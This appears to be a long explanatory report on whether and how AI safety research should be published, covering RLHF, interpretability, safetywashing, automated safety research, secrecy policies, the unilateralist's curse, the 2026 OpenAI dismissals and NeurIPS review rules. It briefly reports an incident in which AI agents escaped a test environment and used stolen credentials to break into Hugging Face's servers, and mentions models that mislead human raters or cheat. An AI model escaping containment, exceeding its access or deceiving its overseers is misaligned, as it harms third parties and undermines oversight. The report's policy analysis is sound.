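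Saving two years on safety research helps only if it shortens the slowest part of the work. Suppose protection requires both safety tests, which one team needs five years to develop, and a theory, which another team needs eleven years to develop because each step depends on the last. A paper that cuts the work on tests to three years would not make protection ready any sooner, so even a small acceleration of AI would leave everyone worse off. Researchers who say that their work helps safety twice as much as capabilities therefore also need to say which safety problem will take the longest to solve.

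Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, and show that it improves the balance between them. The most cautious researchers would choose methods that barely affect general capabilities. Some researchers object that they must advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that plenty of other people are already doing it.

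### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed case. Training a language model to predict text does not by itself make it good at following instructions, so developers have people compare several of its answers to the same request. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

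Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI, where he worked from 2017 to early 2021. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He had expected simple human feedback to have problems, because people cannot always tell whether an action is good and a model might learn to mislead them. He was more interested in methods that might fix this, such as having AI systems help people judge other systems. But those methods also required models to learn from expensive human judgments, which most researchers he talked to thought was impractical. He wanted to show that the basic version worked so that people would start on its deeper problems.

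RLHF also turned out to be commercially valuable. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, according to a comment on Christiano's post. In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

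Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that imitation was a poor substitute, because it behaved aggressively toward some users and was, in his words, "economically unviable". But he was relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF.

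Habryka and Christiano were closer on the size of the effect than they first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would have added 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought the $10 billion sped up AGI three to five times as much as the same amount of other AI investment, which would raise Christiano's estimate to roughly three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

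Christiano also argued that other researchers would have developed RLHF anyway. One critic replied that in that case his work had done no good for safety either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters, which is true of any harm from the work as well as any benefit.

Christiano's other defense was that slow progress now may mean sudden progress later. If models seem less useful than they could be, investment will jump when people find out. He thinks most useful safety work will happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he would rather see those systems arrive gradually. This argument is less persuasive if governments or companies would use a delay to prepare.

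All these estimates concern the effect of doing the research, which is larger than the effect of publishing it. OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT with RLHF without ever publishing a paper on the method. By Habryka's account, Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, was the only other company focused on capabilities that had set up such training before ChatGPT. If he is right, five years of publication had done little to help rivals, and ChatGPT did far more to lead them to adopt the method. Publication did let outside researchers study the method's flaws, which was Christiano's purpose. The case for withholding the papers is therefore weak, even for someone who regrets the research.

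### Looking inside neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect when a model is deceiving them. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) argues that publication lets more people build on the work, attracts newcomers and exposes mistakes. A later case supports this last point. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that could not be compared.

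Hobbhahn and Chan see three ways that interpretability could advance capabilities. Researchers might directly discover a better design, their findings might give other people ideas for one, or their tools might help developers diagnose problems and improve models faster. In early 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case of the first and only two of the second. This did not reassure them much, because they expected the tools to become useful for capabilities about as fast as for safety. Interpretability may have done little harm by then because it did not yet work well.

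One proposal is to judge each project separately. Finding one more small mechanism inside a model carries very little risk, while a fundamental insight into how networks store information could lead to much more efficient designs. The riskiest results would be shown to a few trusted people first. Having published minor papers without harm is weak evidence that a major one is safe to publish, since a few findings probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm.

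Researchers drew opposite conclusions from the small size of the field. One, commenting on the post, argued that publishing must help safety more in relative terms because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. That holds if only interpretability researchers can use a finding, but if anyone can use it, the larger group will probably benefit more. Another commenter quoted a writer who would accept capabilities moving ahead by six months over five years if everyone then had good tools for looking inside their models. He expected such tools to improve through thousands of small contributions, which secrecy would prevent.

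#### From induction heads to new architectures

The two cases that Hobbhahn and Chan knew of began with research at Anthropic. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, which are parts of a Transformer that continue a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" the next time it sees "Harry". The researchers suggested that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text it has just read, though their evidence for larger models was only correlational.

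*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to improve state space models, a rival to the Transformer. A Transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models carry forward a compressed memory instead, and the computation they need grows almost in proportion to length, but they were worse at language. The team tested them on two artificial tasks. On the one based on induction heads, a Transformer's attention mechanism scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. The failures suggested that these models could not recall and compare earlier tokens well enough, so the team designed a new layer, H3, to do both, and it scored 100% on the same task.

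H3 also did better than the two older designs on real text. A model built with it had a perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, of 21.0, compared with 24.0 for the better of the older designs and 20.6 for a Transformer. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) credits tests from mechanistic interpretability with helping to guide another new design. *Mamba* (2023), a later and better-known design, uses the induction-head task as a test, but this does not show that the task inspired it.

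The link is therefore real but limited. Hobbhahn and Chan report that the teams behind both papers confirmed that induction heads were a core motivation. However, H3 also drew on an existing technique called linear attention, and its second test task came from a different paper and exposed similar weaknesses. Fu and colleagues might well have found the problem without Anthropic's work. Some later commercial models, such as AI21's Jamba, combine Mamba layers with attention, but interpretability research contributed little to them. Anthropic's paper probably saved a few designers some time, but nobody has shown that it noticeably sped up the development of the most capable models.

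Broader studies of how models work may have contributed more to capabilities. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits research on attention with "numerous fundamental improvements", and also counts informal analysis by model developers as interpretability. Under that definition, much interpretability work has no particular connection to safety, so a rule for safety researchers would not cover it.

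### Safetywashing

A company can also present an ordinary improvement in capabilities as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and examines how far common safety tests measure general ability.

They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those results. They then checked whether the models that ranked highest on this score also ranked highest on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

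| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about long texts correctly | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognizes everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
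| Resists attempts to talk it out of its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Does not simply agree with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests mostly tracked general ability, so developers could raise them just by training a larger model. On some others, including the last two in the table, more capable models tended to do worse. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety test report its correlation with capability.

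These figures show that more capable models score higher on certain safety tests. They do not measure capability externalities, which are the effects of safety research on capability. A researcher might, for example, improve a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model any better at mathematics. But the results do mean that calling a paper "safety research" is not a good enough reason to publish it.

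A more direct check is to test the same model before and after applying a safety method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). The best method for each problem improved safety on a test that was not used to develop the method. General knowledge scores held steady or rose in eight cases, and mathematics scores did so in seven, but scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten. So safety gains do not have to come from higher general ability. However, the check was designed to catch large losses of ability and could miss a drop of up to about 11 points.

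### Automating safety research

Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent those methods, which raises a harder publication question. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared survey of earlier work, and each proposed a way to train a small model. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results with each other and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

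The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems for which researchers submitted ideas. The comparison favors the agents, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Someone could replace the safety tests with programming or mathematics tests and leave most of this system unchanged. The system might even work better that way. Chen and colleagues warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* reaches a similar conclusion by scoring ten research areas on how much automation would speed them up. Capability research averages 6.45 out of 10 and safety research 5.21. The author spent about a week on the estimate and chose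 the weights by judgment, so the ranking is more informative than the exact scores.

The stakes are high if AI research is automated soon. Lermen (2026) cites interviews in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028.

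Authors disagree about what safety researchers should release in response. The forecast recommends publishing internal notes, failed experiments and records of how researchers work, so that AI systems can learn to do safety research, though it acknowledges that some of its proposals could also speed up capabilities. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* expresses more concern about practical safety methods. Companies cannot rely on automated researchers that cheat or mislead them, so a method that makes these systems trustworthy also makes them useful for advancing AI. The essay recommends putting more effort into safety tests that future automated researchers can work toward.

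Tests and clear statements of problems seem better to publish than general research tools. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly taking over the technical work, and that the main difficulty is turning vague worries about AI into precise questions. A good question about deception mostly helps people who study deception, whereas a system that can run any kind of experiment helps everyone. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* similarly distinguishes automating a procedure that people have designed from automating research itself, including the ideas. Publishing software that runs a fixed set of safety checks helps rivals much less than publishing a general research agent.

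### Three rules for deciding

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, faced this decision with an earlier system. Their agents studied how to train a strong model using supervision only from a weaker one, a problem people will face if AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. The agents outperformed human researchers, and the team published the code. Whether it should have depends on which of three possible rules one applies.

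| Rule | Decision about the code | How the rule can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish unless clearly harmful | Publish, because nobody can point to a specific harm | An important finding gets out before anyone recognizes the danger |
| Withhold unless clearly safe | Withhold, because others could adapt the agents to capability research | Safety researchers lose most of the useful work too |
| Publish if safety gains more than capabilities | Depends on what each group could already do | Researchers who want to publish overestimate the benefit to safety |

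Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan collected, comes close to the first rule. He calls "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard for a field that needs to grow, and thinks that most research harmful enough to withhold is not worth doing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, moved toward the opposite rule in 2018, when it began keeping its results private by default. If Hobbhahn and Chan are right that interpretability work becomes more useful for capabilities as it becomes more useful for safety, a strict version of that rule would block the best safety work first.

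To compare the benefits, Wen and colleagues would have to ask who lacked such a system. Leading AI companies can build their own research agents, so the code may have saved them little work. Safety researchers at universities probably gained more, but so did smaller AI developers. The team could test this by comparing its agents with publicly available ones on an ordinary capability problem. If the team's agents did no better, releasing the code would do little to speed up the AI race. If they did much better, the team could publish its findings about supervision and withhold the code.

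Comparing a paper's safety benefits with its effect on capabilities takes time, and most papers do not need it. Publishing by default is reasonable for a small interpretability result or a new test for deception. A general research agent or a fundamental insight into how networks learn deserves the full comparison, preferably by someone who gets no credit for the paper.

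## How do research organizations decide what to publish?

Pre-publication review means assessing a finding's hazards before it leaves the organization or is published. Reviewers can publish by default and look for reasons to withhold, or withhold by default and look for reasons to publish. The default matters because busy people will not examine every finding closely, and it decides what happens to the ones they don't examine.

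### Secrecy by default at MIRI

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made most of its research nondisclosed by default. Results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop publishing all its findings openly.

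MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about AI, such as what it means for a system to pursue a goal. In 2017 it began looking for a new foundation for AI that people could understand better than today's neural networks. Nate Soares, its executive director, gave several reasons for keeping this work private.

He wanted researchers to think more freely. Those who expected to publish had been avoiding ideas that might help someone build more powerful AI, because they had not had time to work out where the ideas led. MIRI then tried closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a long approval process. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers only if they wanted to release it. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own impressions,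 and feeling freer does not necessarily lead to better work.

Soares also argued that nobody could predict how others would use a basic insight, and he gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which makes errors easier to control but does not make computers faster. He thought MIRI should spread its results widely if they were like that. Probability theory also looks harmless, since it cannot by itself recognize a picture of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its results would resemble, so it preferred to wait before publishing, possibly for a very long time.

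Third, Soares thought his colleagues would make faster progress if they did not have to explain half-formed ideas or defend them to a wide audience. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were far less useful to other people than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them. Few machine learning researchers used MIRI's earlier theories anyway.

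MIRI expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors that its work deserved support. The longer MIRI withheld a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision seemed useful, if only because it would produce data about the consequences.

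By the end of 2020, Soares had concluded that the research MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, although in 2018 it had deliberately left outreach to others. It also continued some technical research. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, because the program was speculative from the start. But outsiders could not examine most of the work, so nobody knows whether a critic would have found the problem sooner. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the results were dangerous enough to justify hiding them.

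### Access lists at Conjecture

MIRI announced a default and explained its reasons, and Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) adds detailed rules about who may know what. The company sorts whole projects into three levels of secrecy because staff can keep track of a few secret projects more easily than hundreds of secret ideas.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before it moves to the next level |
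|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Everyone on the project, including the coordinator |
| Private | Chosen groups, such as the staff of another safety organization | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Does not apply |

At Conjecture, each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and what they may discuss more widely. A coordinator has access to every project. The company gave this job to its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and named three successors in order. Anyone can ask him to make a project secret, and he must agree unless he can justify refusing.

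Conjecture explained its short lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95 to the 30th power, or 21%. If each person is 99% reliable, the chance is still only 74%. With five people, the chances would be 77% and 95%, respectively.

The policy also covers attention hazards. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture uses a known technique to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in one, because this could point competitors toward it. But if someone asks directly, staff should admit that they have a policy of withholding some information and explain why.

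These rules give the coordinator a great deal of power. He has the final word when a team disagrees about sharing a secret with someone, and he can veto a newcomer whom the whole team accepts. He also decides whether a leak was intentional, and an intentional leak means dismissal. Conjecture limits this power in two ways. Everyone who knows the secret can see how he reached his decision about a leak, and if he is the suspect, his first successor judges the case. When Conjecture published the policy, it was still asking trusted outsiders to serve as a further check.

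Anthropic takes a more flexible approach. Its staff have said it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. They weigh the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and difficult cases go to a formal review. OpenAI's Charter predicted that the organization would publish less. In late 2018, OpenAI's Clark said it was still in the early stages of acting on that prediction.

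Judging each case separately lets a company respond to dangers it did not foresee when it wrote its rules. But a company that promises only to weigh harms and benefits can defend almost any decision, so outsiders cannot tell when it has broken its promise. Anthropic's deadlines for publishing software flaws are easier to check because they are set in days.

### Scoring a finding with RAND's framework

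RAND's framework for biosecurity research is one way to make such judgments more consistent. Atanda and colleagues designed it for their own center, which also studies the use of AI in biology. Researchers assess a project before it starts, while it is under way and before they publish.

Suppose a team at a research center wants to measure how much a public AI model helps beginners with laboratory work. Before submitting the proposal, the lead researcher fills in a form, which usually takes less than half an hour. She has to say whether the project might discover a new kind of information hazard, create a new example of a known kind or make an existing one worse. She answers "maybe", so she also has to describe the worrying information, who could misuse it, how much harm they could do and how she would reduce the risk. She then describes the project's benefits, including any unrelated to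 security, and the center's leaders approve the project.

A month later, the team finds that a certain series of questions makes the model much better at explaining why an experiment failed. The second form is due within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the project's midpoint. It has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Four cover the likelihood of harm, on a scale from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), and another four cover the consequences, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

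The team's likelihood scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2 average 3, or roughly an even chance. Its consequence scores of 2, 3, 2 and 1 average 2. The framework converts these averages into "anchored" scores, which here are also 3 and 2. The team then looks up the anchored scores in a five-by-five matrix that assigns each combination to one of four risk groups.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Carry on without restrictions |
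| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish it without hazardous parts such as the method or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

A likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 make the finding an intermediate risk. The team can therefore report how much the model helped beginners, but should leave out the series of questions. The team fills in both forms again at the end of the project. If it has learned that the same questions work on every leading model, it may give higher scores and have to restrict the results further.

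The matrix is least reliable for unlikely disasters, as Atanda and colleagues acknowledge. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance of harm both get the lowest likelihood score. If the harm were a million deaths, the expected deaths would be 100 and 10,000 respectively, but both risks would get the same score. The framework's designers advise reviewers to calculate the expected harm directly in such cases. This matters for AI because many of the worst harms researchers worry about are both unlikely and extreme.

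The scores also depend on researchers who may not know the answers. They can reply "I don't know" when asked whether anyone could prevent misuse or detect it early, and the center's leaders then examine those points more closely. The leaders can consult a board that includes outside experts, but they choose when to do so and make the final decision.

### A committee with outsiders and a public log

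In July 2026 Navaie proposed a procedure that gives outsiders a larger role. A committee would judge every proposal to withhold part of a safety study. Its members would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one expert from outside the organization. If the necessary knowledge is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, unless the study claims to reduce the risk of catastrophic failure. For studies that a company uses to justify deploying an AI system, Navaie wants a permanent body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical experiments.

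The committee would have to write down five things:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible the harm is and how large it could be;
- whether a milder measure, such as removing a few details, would be enough;
- how widely the organization will share the material;
- the date or event that will prompt a new decision.

If any of these is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. Conjecture, by contrast, places the burden of proof on the coordinator, who has to justify refusing a request for secrecy.

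Each restriction would also appear in a public log. For the hypothetical finding above, the entry might record that the team withheld the questions it asked the model, that it published everything else, and that the committee would reconsider in a year or when the developer had fixed the model. The committee's members would sign the entry under their own names. Anyone could argue that the restriction was too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date had passed. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would have to be people who took no part in the first decision.

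If the idea itself is hazardous, a rival might learn where to look from even a vague entry. Critics may also struggle to challenge a restriction if they know only what kind of material is missing. And the lead researcher, who may have a personal interest in the outcome, sits on the first committee. Still, a named outsider who has seen the evidence offers the public more assurance than a decision the organization makes alone. Navaie found no independent verification in a small pilot sample of safety papers, so such a check would be a considerable change.

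### When the most optimistic group decides

A good procedure inside one organization cannot stop another from publishing the same finding. Suppose ten groups independently discover something that would do more harm than good if anyone released it. Each group reviews it carefully, but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that a given group gets it right is 0.9, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%. The chance that at least one group releases the finding is therefore:

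1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

When any one of several groups can release information, the most optimistic group decides, so release happens too often even if nobody is careless or malicious. This is called the unilateralist's curse. If each group independently has a 10% chance of releasing the information, the chance that at least one of 20 groups releases it is 88%.

The groups could reduce the risk by agreeing to act together. The table shows what would happen under different rules. In the last column, the finding is harmless and worth publishing, but each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous.

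| Groups that must judge release safe | Chance of releasing a harmful finding | Chance of blocking a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65% | Almost 0% |
| Any two | 26% | Almost 0% |
| Six of the ten | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten | Almost 0% | 65% |

Giving every group a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic group decides and harmless findings stay secret too often. This can also happen inside an organization. At Conjecture, everyone on a secret project must agree before it moves to the less restricted "private" category. If six people are on the list and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting wrongly, at least one will block a harmless release 47% of the time. Conjecture accepts this error because it considers a leak potentially catastrophic.

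Majority voting looks almost perfect in the table because the calculation assumes the groups' mistakes are independent. Real groups read the same papers and often share the same assumptions. If all ten relied on the same study, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of releasing a harmful finding would be 10% under every rule. A vote therefore helps more when the voters have different expertise and form their opinions before hearing anyone else's.

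Voting also requires groups to know about one another. A group that asks nine rivals whether to publish a secret reveals it to all of them, and some may vote against publication to keep a competitor from getting the credit. A small panel that every group trusts would avoid much of these problems. Conjecture similarly planned to consult outsiders, and for joint projects it wanted both organizations to agree on someone who could settle disputes.

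A group that cannot arrange a vote can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. If it has reason to think several capable groups have held the same finding for some time without publishing, it should consider whether they saw a danger it missed. Their silence is weak evidence of danger, though, because they may be protecting a trade secret.

### Is it a hazard or a trade secret?

A company often has both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the same information, as OpenAI had for withholding the reasoning of its o1 model. Conjecture's examples of hazardous information all concern ways to train networks faster, which any AI company would want to keep from its competitors.

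Outsiders can look for evidence of a company's motives in how it behaves when safety and profit conflict. A company gives some evidence that its concern for safety is sincere when it withholds a dangerous result even though publishing it would attract customers, or when it publishes a useful safety method that its rivals would otherwise have to develop themselves. If every restriction also protects the company's products, its safety reasons deserve more suspicion.

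Asking what would end a restriction also helps separate safety reasons from business ones. A software flaw becomes much less dangerous once users have installed a fix, and a laboratory method may become less dangerous once a treatment exists. A company that withholds research because it is hazardous should be able to name such a condition, or explain why there is none. A trade secret, by contrast, stays valuable for as long as competitors lack it. Navaie's required review date would make this difference easier to see, especially if the public log stated whether each restriction was for safety, business or both.

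Companies can keep commercial secrets and still publish evidence about safety. Navaie points out that drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish their trial plans and the harmful side effects they find. An AI company could similarly publish how it tested a model and how often the model failed, while withholding how it trained the model.

Organizations that sell nothing can have other reasons for secrecy. MIRI said it wanted to spare its researchers the pressure of justifying their intuitions to a wide audience. Secrecy may have helped them concentrate, but it also protected weak ideas from criticism. A nonprofit is less likely to have a commercial motive for calling its research too dangerous to publish, but its claim still needs checking.

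### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside checks depend on employees being able to talk to the people who carry them out. In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers publicly disagreed about the limits of those conversations.

The dispute followed a security incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, had access for six days, which critics considered too little. METR published a detailed report in late August.

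On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang managed programs on the safety team. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Nolan cites reports that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization, including some about the design of OpenAI's infrastructure.

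OpenAI has defended the dismissals without giving details. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several policy violations, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said in a public statement that the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It added that its work required a high degree of trust.

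The researchers reject this account. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also gave an account of his or her own case:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
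- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked the company to remove it, which it failed to do. By her account, she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

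They also deny leaking information to the press about a new OpenAI model that was harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues fear that the dismissals will discourage other employees from raising concerns, and that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access.

The law probably offers the researchers little protection. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, who says that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, the police or someone inside their own company. Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety organization, and thought there probably should not be one. He did not judge whether OpenAI had acted rightly, because he did not know what the employees had shared or with whom.

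The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Plans of a company's infrastructure could help thieves as well as competitors, so OpenAI may have had good reason to restrict them. An employer may also have legal reasons not to discuss individual dismissals. But OpenAI described the alleged violations only in general terms, so the public cannot compare them with the researchers' explanations. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct favorably.

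OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues say the company was still developing them during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI could help resolve this disagreement by publishing the rules that applied at the time, without revealing any of the information they protected. The researchers have asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups from now on. An access list like Conjecture's would be one way to do this, because it would record in advance which outsiders could know about a project and what employees could tell them.

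## What do conferences, journals and professional bodies require?

A conference can set rules for everyone who wants to publish there, while an internal policy binds only one organization. Since 2020, the machine learning conference NeurIPS has required authors to consider the social consequences of their work, and it has sent some papers to ethics reviewers. These reviewers deal with problems such as biased data, underpaid workers and undisclosed security flaws, so information hazards are only part of their job.

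### From an impact statement to a checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include an impact statement describing the work's possible social consequences, good and bad. The statement did not count toward the page limit, and researchers with theoretical papers could write that they foresaw no consequences. The organizers warned in their call for papers that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds, but promised on another page not to reject one solely because of its impact statement. The two policies are compatible, since a paper can be unethical however its authors describe it. But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, thought the conflicting wording invited confusion.

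The organizers dropped the separate statement after one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The checklist that replaced the statement also covered reproducibility, research ethics and limitations. Authors could now discuss harmful consequences anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted toward the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine, so it left less room for results.

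NeurIPS still uses a checklist, and its organizers reject any paper without one before review. The NeurIPS (2026) version has 16 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a sentence or two of justification. A justified "no" is generally not a reason to reject the paper. Two questions bear directly on dangerous findings. One is whether the paper discusses positive and negative social impacts, and the other is whether it describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse.

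The guidance on social impacts leaves out most research that speeds up AI. Authors who improve an image generator should mention that people could use it to make deepfakes, but authors who present a general method for training neural networks need not mention that it would help people train deepfake generators faster. This spares many authors from writing empty warnings, but they also never have to consider acceleration, the only harm that Conjecture's internal policy covers. The question about safeguards applies to data and models, not to a dangerous method that the paper explains.

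NeurIPS also requires authors to state whether their paper gives enough information to reproduce its main results, and warns that reviewers will not look kindly on a "no". This could discourage authors from withholding a dangerous method. They may keep their code private or give only limited access to a model, but the guidance does not mention withholding part of a method because it is dangerous.

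### What authors wrote in 2020

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined the short-lived impact statement across all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences. Researchers in effect declined to provide one for 10% of papers, most often for theoretical work.

| Subject area | Declined to write a statement | Average length |
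|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Across all the papers, authors used "positive" and its synonyms an average of 4.6 times per statement, and "negative" and its synonyms 3.6 times. This suggests that authors preferred to write about benefits, although word counts are a crude measure.

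Nanayakkara and colleagues read statements in random order and stopped at 300, when further ones added few new themes. Some authors discussed only benefits, and some wrote that their work had no negative consequences. Others described the benefits at length and then added a brief caveat. One paper on reinforcement learning ended by saying that any such method might have military uses and that "our work is no exception".

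| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Labor | 6% |
| Media, especially misinformation | 6% |

Authors generally presented efficiency as a benefit, for instance because it saved money or energy. They also tended to welcome wider access to a technology, which came up in 6% of the statements. Someone worried about acceleration or misuse might count both as risks. The statements therefore show which problems authors already recognized, and a hazard that few of them had considered would rarely appear.

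In a survey of 50 researchers cited by Nanayakkara and colleagues, most had spent less than two hours on their statement, and respondents described it as a burden. None of this evidence shows whether the requirement changed anyone's research. The published statements come only from accepted papers, and they might not show that a researcher abandoned a project or withheld some code after thinking about its risks.

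### How ethics review works

Technical reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. Specialists then comment on its risks and suggest changes, and the authors can reply. In 2020 the organizers requested these reviews only for papers they were otherwise likely to accept, so the first row of the table is not comparable with the others.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged or reviewed | Published outcome |
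|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 9,400 | 13 reviewed | 4 rejected and 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 flagged | 1 rejected and 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 flagged | 4 recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
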